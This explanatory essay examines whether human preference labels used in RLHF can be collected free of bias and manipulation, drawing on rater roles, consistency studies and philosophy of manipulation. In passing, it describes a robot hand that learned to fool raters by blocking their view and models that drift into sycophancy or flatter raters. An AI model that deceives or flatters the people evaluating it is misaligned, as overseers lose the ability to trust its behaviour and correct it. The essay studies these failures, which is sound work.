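# Whether human feedback for AI training can be collected free of manipulation and bias

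## How preference labels train a model, and where influence can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI established the standard method in 2022 with InstructGPT, a language model tuned to follow instructions, and ChatGPT made it famous later that year.

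A rater is anyone whose judgments are used in this training, whether a paid contractor or an ordinary user. A preference label records one judgment, either that one output is better than another or a score for a single output. Developers rely on these labels because nobody can write a formula for what makes an answer helpful or kind, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, gives this gap between judging and writing as a core reason the method works. The gap is also a weakness, because where no correct answer exists to check against, the labels are the main evidence of what people want. If the rater's pay or the screen layout influenced the labels, training provides no independent way to detect this.

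### From outputs to a trained model

Training starts with a language model that has learned to continue text. In an example from Lambert, one such model completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 by naming George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated events and calendar trivia. Developers first fine-tune the model on example questions and answers so that it replies as an assistant would. They then apply RLHF, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the language model against it.

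To collect feedback, developers gather prompts and sample two or more outputs for each. They try to sample from the model being trained or a closely related one, since models phrase things differently and labels on one model's text are less useful for training another. Raters then compare the outputs, often on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one output. Before training, developers usually reduce each comparison to a "chosen" and a "rejected" output, which discards most of this detail.

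The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a small added layer, so that it outputs one number instead of text. Training adjusts it until chosen outputs tend to score above rejected ones. In the last step, the language model generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because the score only approximates people's judgment, and optimising hard for it can produce answers that people would judge to be worse. Developers often repeat this process; Meta's data collection for Llama 2 had 14 stages. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the labelled pairs themselves. This method still relies on the labels, so whatever influenced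 them can still affect the model.

### The assumption of one stable preference

Turning choices into scores requires a theory of how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each output a hidden score r, and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between the scores:

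P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If outputs A and B have equal scores, the labels should split evenly. If A scores 1 point higher, about 73% of labels should favour A, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88% should. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these percentages. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the dataset. A pair's loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below.

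The formula rests on the assumption that a stable preference exists for each pair and that each label is a noisy sample of it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call this the stable target assumption. Casper and colleagues write the usual model of data collection as y = f(H, x, ε), where y is the feedback, H is a human, x is an example and ε is random noise. The model has no separate terms for the rater's wage, the instructions or the screen layout. Casper and colleagues add that this framework departs from reality in several ways.

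Raters' preferences depart substantially from the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert points out that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular, so that a rater favours A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of single scores can reproduce that pattern. A rater may also have had no opinion before the question appeared, or may form one while answering. Bradley-Terry fitting produces a score in all of these cases, and the score looks the same as one based on a settled judgment.

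### Three places where influence enters

One source of influence is the rater's self-interest. Employers often pay per example, and Casper and colleagues note that this gives raters a reason to cut corners. bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a report on well-paid AI training work, describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time allowed per task, with no pay for work that ran over. A rater in that position has good reason to favour whichever answer is quicker to assess. Raters can also have a stake in the finished model and choose labels to steer it.

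Influence can also enter through the instructions raters receive and the interface they use. The instructions for InstructGPT included pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless, and OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers' judgments. That is a defensible way to get consistent data, but the labels then partly reflect the researchers' own judgments. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023, they knew of no public research on how the framing of instructions changes the results. Lambert writes that "every interface shapes the preference it captures" and compares five designs: a research form showing a whole conversation, two ChatGPT answers side by side, a public comparison site with a button for ties, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a grid of images to pick from.

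The outputs themselves can also sway raters. Length, formatting and even an answer's opening words can affect a rater's judgment apart from its content, and so can a confident tone in a wrong answer. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which raters watched flat images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight instead of towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference on the screen. This kind of influence also grows over repeated rounds of training, because whatever raters prefer in one round becomes more common in the next round's outputs. This is one way a model can develop sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

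The reward model combines all of this into a single score, without separating the part that came from helpfulness from the part that came from the position of a button.

### Why more labels do not cure a shared push

These influences would matter much less if they pushed labels in all directions. One tired rater clicks A by mistake, another clicks B, and over thousands of labels the mistakes cancel out. The margin of error around an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent labels, so collecting a hundred times as many cuts it to a tenth. But systematic error pushes labels in one direction, so it stays in the average no matter how many labels are collected.

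Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express the pooled share of labels that favour answer A as p + fδ. Here p is the share under neutral conditions, f is the fraction of labels that raters give under some shared condition, and δ is the amount by which that condition moves the share.

Suppose that 45% of labels favour A under neutral conditions, so B is slightly better liked. In 30% of the data, a shared condition, such as a pay rule, a misleading instruction or a layout that favours A, raises A's share to 80%. The shift δ is 35 percentage points, and the pooled share is 45 + 0.30 × 35 = 55.5%. The fitted gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds, log(share / (1 − share)). For contrast, the table also includes a case in which raters toss a coin for the same 30% of labels.

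| What happens to 30% of the labels | Share for A among them | Pooled share for A | Fitted gap, r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 45% | −0.20 |
| Raters toss a coin | 50% | 46.5% | −0.14 |
| A shared condition favours A | 80% | 55.5% | +0.22 |

The coin-tossers shrink B's lead by nearly a third, but B stays ahead. Random error averages out completely only when it centres on the true share, and coin tosses centre on one half. The shared condition reverses the order even though 70% of the labels are sound, and would do so whenever more than one label in seven was affected.

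Collecting more data makes the developers very sure of the wrong order. With 100 independent labels, there is still roughly a one in eight chance that A gets a minority by luck, which would give the right order. With 1,000 labels, that chance falls well below one in a thousand.

If optimisation then solves the training problem exactly, a change of Δr in the reward gap multiplies the odds of the model producing A instead of B by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the example Δr is 0.42, so the odds rise by about half when λ is 1 and almost seventyfold when λ is 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution, and a reward model that fits many pairs at once will not match any single pair exactly, so these figures illustrate the direction and mechanism of the effect rather than forecast its size.

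Shared conditions cause a second problem, easily confused with the shift itself. Raters who work for the same vendor under the same rules tend to make similar errors, so their labels carry less information than the same number of independent labels would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, are worth about 48 independent ones. This correlation does not change the size of the shift but makes it harder to estimate. Checks for disagreement between raters will also miss the shift, because raters under the same pressure agree with each other.

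Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their values for illustration, and the condition they are interested in, sustained distress among raters, is a hypothesis without direct evidence so far. The arithmetic holds for any shared condition, but it depends on the assumption that one set of conditions is neutral and that 45% is therefore the right answer, which is much harder to establish than the arithmetic itself.

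### Who gives feedback now, and what it is still for

The leading companies still use contract raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The contractors are increasingly experts. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on this labour market, reports that about 30,000 professionals a week work through one such platform, Mercor. bianet lists programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists among these firms' recruits.

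Ordinary users also provide feedback, often with a single click. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal.

Human preference labels are no longer the only training signal in post-training (the stages after a model has learned to predict text). For mathematics and code, developers use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs the code, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that being able to check an answer still does not settle what to reward or by how much. Developers also combine the two approaches. The last stage of the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a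 Chinese reasoning model, uses both checkable problems and reward models for general preferences.

In AI feedback, a model compares the outputs instead of a person. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way around the bottleneck of human annotation. Much of its appeal is price, since Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. In a prominent version, Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model judges outputs against written principles. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) state in *Claude’s Constitution* that the document plays "a crucial role in our training process", and Anthropic describes the values in it as the target of post-training for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026. The constitution has not replaced human raters, however, as the Sonnet 5 document names both.

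A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. An expert or a model writes the list, and an AI judge scores outputs against it. According to 凤凰网, companies turned to rubrics because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where a program cannot check the answer. An expert who writes a rubric decides in advance what counts as good, rather than choosing between answers, and pay and instructions can influence that decision too.

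Developers have not disclosed how much their newest models rely on human preference labels. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI labels about as good as human ones, while the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also reports that, as of 2026, no openly released model comes with fully open human preference data and a description of how it was collected. His rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI-generated preference data is low-noise and high-bias. If so, human labels are the better foundation, because more data can reduce the effect of noise but not of bias. But the rule assumes that raters' errors are mostly independent, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured how correlated the errors of RLHF raters are.

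## What a preference label measures, and what would count as bias

Bias is departure from a target. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high is biased because the person standing on it has an actual weight, which a better scale could confirm. In the worked example about pay and layout, the target was the 45% share for answer A. Real preference data comes with no such target, so before calling a label biased, a developer has to say what it should have measured, and that thing must have existed when the label was collected.

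### Three roles for a rater

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters, which developers rarely spell out. Under extension, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case, so the right label is the one the designers would have given, and they can overrule any label they disagree with. Under evidence, raters tell the designers something they didn't know, either a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. Under authority, raters settle a question because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group of the public whose verdict gives designers a reason to act even when they disagree with it. A single rater doesn't have this authority, and the designers probably have to consent to the arrangement.

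The raters' role determines how to choose and check them. If they extend the designers' judgment, it makes sense to hire people who think like the designers and to test them against answers the designers have already given. For a question about medication, the developer wants people who know medicine, and disagreement among them is a warning sign. If the raters represent the public, there is no answer key to test them against, and their disagreement is information about the public.

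Suppose raters get a single instruction, to choose the answer that best fits company policy. Coyne gives nearly this wording as typical of extension. The policy is to stay out of politics, and the raters compare two replies to a user who asks who won the 2020 US election. One reply names the winner and the other declines to answer. Suppose also that the designers would decline every time, and that 40% of a representative panel would prefer the refusal without the instruction and 90% with it.

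| Instruction | Labels for the refusal | Distance from the designers' view (100%) | Distance from the panel's own view (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of policy | 40% | 60 points | 0 points |
| "Choose what best fits company policy" | 90% | 10 points | 50 points |

The instruction removes most of the error if the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment, but it creates a 50-point error if their job is to decide on the public's behalf, because it answers the question the developer convened them to answer. The labels are the same either way, so a developer can't tell from them alone which description is correct. Coyne would give this question to raters with the authority to decide it because, although the election has a known winner, whether a chatbot should refuse to name him raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

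Coyne concludes that one pipeline cannot combine extension and authority. Selecting raters who agree with the designers, training them on worked examples and overriding them when they stray are all reasonable ways to extend a judgment, but each removes the independence that authority depends on. OpenAI practised extension when it selected raters for InstructGPT with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement, and its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's researchers in 2022 let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this as evidence, although the researchers also discussed hard cases with the raters in a chat channel.

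Raters could read OpenAI's three criteria (helpful, truthful and harmless) as asking for company policy, community standards or their personal opinion. The reward model then learns from a mixture of answers to different questions, which Coyne calls fragmentation and suspects is part of why raters often agree so little. A company can also steer raters and then present their labels to the public as independent judgment. Responsibility for harmful outputs then seems to pass to the raters, even though the designers have kept most of the control.

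One might object that raters have no real authority, because the designers write the task and pay them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then keep their distance from them, and that AI companies could do the same. This shows that raters could have authority, but the examples Coyne finds are research methods such as "jury learning", in which the developer still chooses which groups' labels should decide a classifier's output, and in what proportion.

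### Whether the rater has a preference

Raters need opinions of their own if they speak for a community or decide on its behalf, but under extension they can do without them if they know what the designers think.

People often state a preference when they have none. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published a study of people who had answered the same political questions at different times. On several issues their answers correlated so weakly that many seemed to be responding at random. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this work to AI training. It describes such answers as non-attitudes, which people with no opinion give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The distribution of answers shifts sharply when survey designers add a "don't know" option, but most preference tasks push raters to choose.

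A rater with a constructed preference does have reasons, but assembles them on the spot. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people build a preference from whatever considerations the task brings to mind, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already hold. Some people choose A over B when asked to pick and then give B the higher score when asked to rate. Others show a framing effect, responding differently to a treatment described as having 90% survival than to the same treatment described as having 10% mortality. A rater may give such an answer sincerely and still answer differently if the question is worded another way.

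How raters choose when they have no opinion matters a good deal for training. If they choose at random, they act like the coin-tossers in the earlier example, who shrank B's lead but left B ahead. But if most of them fall back on the longer answer or the one on the left, their non-attitudes create a systematic error in favor of those answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues say that many labels are fine. When one of two answers is plainly better, raters probably have a stable preference. Labels are most doubtful on political neutrality, harm, emotional support and controversial advice, where developers rely most on human judgment.

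### One word, several meanings

Raters with firm preferences can still interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third something they can act on. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that asking them again next week will not reveal this difference, because raters who apply their own readings consistently will give the same answers.

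There is good evidence that people mean different things by words like "truthful". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short statements from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Most of those who asked for it used words like "factual" or "accurate" without elaborating. Among those who did elaborate, some wanted all sides presented so that they could make up their own minds, some wanted expert consensus with sources, and some wanted truths that are unpopular or politically incorrect. An answer that reports only the expert consensus could therefore satisfy some of these people and not others.

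The researchers had the same difficulty. Two people coded a sample of the statements using a shared list of values, and their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale attribute the disagreement to consistent differences in how the two coders read particular categories, including the one that covered being helpful and friendly. If researchers with a codebook disagree about that category, raters with a page of instructions can be expected to disagree too.

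Disagreement about what "truthful" means differs from disagreement about values. In the same data, 15% of people mentioned whether an AI should seem human, and of those, 57% wanted it to and 33% rejected the idea. They seem to understand each other but want different things, so a developer might offer both kinds of model. When people disagree because they understand "truthful" differently, the developer should first clarify the question.

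### Inconsistent answers in two datasets

To find out how common unstable answers are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases where the same person had scored nearly the same thing twice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records conversations between 1,500 people and language models, often on subjects where people's values differ. Participants scored up to four models' answers to their opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The prompts were requests that a user might make, and the raters saw no model outputs.

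Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the differences they observed. By that threshold, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Both percentages need careful interpretation. In 70 of the 136 PRISM pairs the two answers differed, so the rater may have thought one was better. When the researchers widened the pool to 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, the rate rose to 54.9%, and it was nearly the same whether the prompts had to match loosely or exactly. If unstable reactions to wording caused the gaps, there should be fewer of them when the prompts are identical. The gaps more likely arose because PRISM participants were scoring different answers to the same prompt, which was their task. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median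 PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine. That figure is much closer to the wider pool's 54.9% than to the 19.9%.

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. The researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the pairs, so a gap of 15 points there could be correct. The other three pairs are the useful ones because they make the same request in different words. In 29.2% of the observations for those three pairs, the two scores differed by more than 15 points, and in 16.7% they differed by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

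The average scores for these pairs show whether raters' inconsistencies lean in one direction, which the inconsistency rate does not. For two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app, 22.2% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the individual differences went in both directions and cancelled out. For the reactor pair, a similar share (24.2%) differed that much, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording moved the group by about 15 points. Only the reactor pair therefore shows a systematic error, and only if the two requests really are equivalent, which a single researcher judged them to be.

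### What the repeated items show

The strictest test used 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person gave different scores, 15 to 90 points apart, to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by likely cause.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
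| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

The 57% figure describes only the 44 cases, all of which involve people who contradicted themselves. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, these cases can't show how often raters contradict themselves, so we can't infer from them what share of all preference labels are non-attitudes. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, landed in the non-attitude group, which the researchers take as support for their categories. But this result was close to guaranteed, because they had sorted the cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference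 about that kind of content.

Some of the cases may not be repeats in the ordinary sense. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X*, a follow-up study, that after the opening turn, PRISM participants saw two further samples from the same model. Two sampled replies to "thank you" can easily be identical. A participant who scored one 100 and the other 50 may have been marking a choice between them. Participants also could not see the slider's numbers, so nobody knowingly scored a greeting at 10 and later at 100.

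### Filtering raters and flipping verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent PluriHarms raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm on average, and across raters, inconsistency and average harm score correlated at −0.65. If these findings are right, inconsistent raters systematically lower the harm scores in the data.

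The 18.6% is hard to reproduce from the details. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and judged the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. The verdict changed on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together that makes 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine the results of two opposite filters. The 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about half as much.

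Some flips would also happen by chance. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the three middle levels of an eleven-level harm scale, and a panel of five could easily reach either verdict on such borderline prompts. A fair comparison would repeatedly drop a random half of the raters and count how many verdicts changed.

A deeper problem is how this analysis measures inconsistency, which it does without using repeated items. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected from a random set of the same number of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the scores varied about as much within the theme as in a random set. But the prompts within a theme range from mild to severe, so scores vary widely for a rater who distinguishes carefully between them and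 vary little for one who scores nearly all of them at the top of the scale.

In an extreme case, two raters might use only the scores 0 and 100. If a share q of the scores are 100, the variance of the scores is 10,000 × q × (1 − q), which shrinks towards zero as q approaches 1.

| Rater | Prompts scored 100 overall | Prompts scored 100 within a harm theme | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
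| Strict | 60% | 95% | 475 / 2,400 = 0.20 |
| Lenient | 30% | 60% | 2,400 / 2,100 = 1.14 |

Both of these people could repeat every score exactly the next day, and the strict one would still look far more consistent because the scale stops at 100. Dividing by each rater's own baseline would correct for this if their scores bunched equally across all themes, but a strict rater's scores bunch most on harm themes. It is unknown how much of the −0.65 comes from this arithmetic. Repeated items would settle it, because they compare each rater's scores for the same prompt.

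Li and colleagues told participants to rate harm by their own values, so a lenient rater isn't mistaken. Removing lenient raters to improve the measurement would bias the data towards the values of strict raters.

The headline is broader than the finding, which is that the wording of a request can greatly change individual judgments of harm and can sometimes change the group's judgment. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted which raters were inconsistent, and the theme accounted for more of the variation than the rater did, so a developer can't solve the problem by screening out a certain kind of rater.

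### Other readings of the same inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the cause of noise in preference labels matters as well as the amount, because a developer should drop non-attitudes but could keep constructed preferences with their wording held fixed. This is their reply to the objection that richer noise models, such as a Bradley-Terry model with an extra term for each rater's reliability, can handle these problems. A sufficiently rich model could represent the difference between the two, but it couldn't learn it from ordinary data, in which each rater sees each item once, because a single answer can't separate the person's preference from the conditions under which they gave it.

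Repeating items is fairly cheap. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job at 50 cents a label adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They want at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, spaced far enough apart that raters don't remember their first answer.

A second objection is that the inconsistency is real but isn't a defect. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a model can reasonably learn that probability. Ghafouri and colleagues largely agree, as long as the variation comes from weighing real considerations differently and not from something like the order of the answers. The follow-up to PRISM suggests that many preferences are partly stable in this way. Kirk and colleagues compared 530 returning participants' scores for four models with their rankings of the same four, and the favourite matched 68.8% of the time, compared with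 25% expected from guessing. Participants' general wishes looked steadier. When shown a statement they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92.0% said it still reflected their preferences, although seeing their own words probably encouraged them to agree.

The simplest explanation is inattention, and the researchers' case against it seems weaker. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it varies with content and wording. But people probably skim greetings more than political arguments, so inattention would vary with content too. The researchers themselves conclude that the rater who gave 47 to a reply that merely repeated the user's message had probably not read it. The scores for "Hello" fit carelessness as well as they fit a missing opinion. The distinction matters because giving raters more time might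 fix carelessness but wouldn't help someone who has no view.

Nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting labels by these tests produces a better reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave that question open.

### Rating as a survey and as moderation

Survey researchers have studied problems like these for decades, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, urged AI developers to learn from them. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF already is a survey combined with content moderation, because developers collect and aggregate people's judgments and the result determines what a model may output. They base the argument on a reading of OpenAI's public reports, system cards and product documents since 2017.

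Survey teams define the population they want to describe, then sample from it. D'Alonzo and colleagues, who focus on how developers select and instruct raters, find that RLHF falls short of established standards for defining that population and for construct validity, meaning whether a question captures the concept it is supposed to. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, and afterwards they filter or merge disagreements. The resulting labels can look like the public's preferences when they mostly reflect the instructions.

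The two halves of this description conflict, and Coyne's roles help explain why. An interviewer who told respondents which answer to prefer would ruin a survey, but a moderation team needs instructions because it would have no policy if each moderator followed personal taste. Instruction is therefore a fault or a necessity depending on whether the developer is running something like a survey or something like a moderation team, and D'Alonzo and colleagues object that companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell.

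The training that raters receive also varies. According to a short course by AAPOR (2026), the American association of public opinion researchers, raters commonly get a PDF of instructions, start on real items immediately with no feedback or chance to ask questions, and have their work checked afterwards. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. This is better training when raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment to new cases, but in a survey of the public's views it would let the researchers' opinions influence the answers.

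### Bias relative to a stated target

A usable target must specify whose judgment the labels should reflect and on what question. Because people form some preferences while answering, it must also specify the conditions, such as the wording and the information available to raters, or a range of conditions to average over. It also needs a rule for people who have no opinion, such as letting them skip the item or record a tie. The same influence can count as bias under one target and as proper training under another.

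| Role of the raters | What the labels should match | Would be bias | Would not be bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' considered choice | Raters following their own taste | Worked examples from the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | A confident tone in a wrong answer | Training in the subject |
| Evidence about a community's views | The spread of views in a defined population | Removing people who disagree with the designers | Recruiting to match the population |
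| Authority | The independent verdict of a representative group | An instruction that settles the contested point | Explaining how the developer will use the verdict |

For a given pair of answers, let q* be the share of labels for answer A that the target implies. Let q(c) be the share that would favour A, on average, if developers collected labels without limit under conditions c. These conditions include who the raters are, what they read and see, and what they stand to gain. Then

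bias = q(c) − q*

Random error is the scatter of a finite sample around q(c), so it is not part of the bias. The definition of bias does not depend on motive, so a misreport meant to steer the model counts in the same way as a shared habit of choosing the longer answer.

Developers seldom know q*, but they can still detect some bias with an invariance test, which checks whether answers stay the same when a feature that should not matter changes. If two conditions are equivalent under the target but give different results, at least one of them must be biased by at least half the difference. The same holds for average scores, so if the two reactor requests are equivalent, with averages of 79.6 and 64.7, at least one average is more than 7 points from the right answer. Passing the test does not rule out bias, because both conditions could be wrong by the same amount.

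Developers also have to state the target before they collect the labels. Otherwise they could choose whichever target the labels match and report a bias of zero. Preference labels are biased when their expected value under the actual conditions of collection differs from the value implied by a target the developers stated in advance.

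## What counts as manipulating a rater

Manipulation depends on how or why someone influenced a rater, while bias depends only on the resulting labels. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and the choice of definition affects which pay rules, screen designs and model outputs a developer would have to remove.

### Persuasion, coercion, instruction and nudging

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish two ways of influencing a decision, by changing a person's options or by changing how the person understands them. Their example is a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She can point out that shoppers stay out later on long days, so late shifts should bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion, because she makes her appeal openly and the staff can turn it down.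 If she threatens to fire anyone who refuses, she is coercing them, because she has removed every acceptable alternative. The staff still understand why they are complying, whereas on this view the target of manipulation does not understand what is influencing them.

Instructions, which raters spend much of their time following, are different again. A developer who tells raters to judge accuracy and ignore tone is telling them what to judge, not giving them a reason to think one answer better. Instructions can still bias labels, as in the earlier example of company policy on elections. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) cites research in which a dataset creator's instructions influenced annotators, an effect that can make a model look better than it is.

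A nudge is a feature of the setting that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding anything or significantly changing their financial incentives. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Defenders of nudges point out that something has to go there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out through the closing doors. On a rating screen, the defence has some force for the order of the answers, because one of them has to come first, but none for a preselected answer, because the developer can leave both buttons unselected.

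### Hidden influence, damaged reasoning, trickery and pressure

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Many AI researchers have adopted this view. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it's unclear what must be hidden, since hardly anyone knows the psychology behind a graphic warning on a cigarette packet. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers can guess roughly why the warning is there. If it turned out that the alcohol industry had paid officials to introduce the warning so that smokers would switch to drinking, the influence would have been hidden in the relevant sense. By this standard, raters need to be roughly right about why the screen looks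 the way it does, but they don't need to be taught about cognitive biases.

A harder objection is that some manipulation, such as nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, happens in the open. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds the "roach motel", a subscription that is exhausting to cancel. Its victims often know exactly what is being done to them. Susser and colleagues would say that people in such cases either can't resist, and so are coerced, or can resist but give in to bad reasons. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation is hidden by definition, exposing it is enough to end it, and the job of resisting falls partly on the victim.

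Another group of accounts defines manipulation by its effect on reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this definition is too narrow if manipulation must bypass reasoning entirely, since it then covers little besides hypnosis, and too broad if any non-rational influence counts, since it then covers dressing well for an interview. More recent versions hold that the manipulator damages the target's reasoning instead of bypassing it. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) includes both, defining manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason.

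The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most. A designer who highlights a trivial typo so that raters will dwell on it could therefore manipulate them without telling them anything false. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account, which requires the influence to be intentional, as influencer-centred.

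Trickery doesn't cover nagging or emotional blackmail, so some philosophers also count non-coercive pressure as manipulation. In a 1986 example, an unconvinced patient who could refuse a drug takes it because the doctor would otherwise be upset. Most writers who discuss pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among several, and Joel Rudinow counted only pressure aimed at a supposed weakness in the target. Without a limit like this, ordinary enforcement of workplace rules would count too. In 2025 Noggle tried to unite trickery and pressure as two ways of inducing a mistake, with pressure leading people to act against their better judgment. Shlomo Cohen argued the same year that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation, and that cases only resemble clear examples of it to a greater or lesser degree.

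### Whether manipulation needs intent

Susser and colleagues, like Noggle, hold that manipulation requires intent. This requirement is hard to apply to RLHF, where a model can learn to flatter raters because flattery earned high scores, without anyone planning it.

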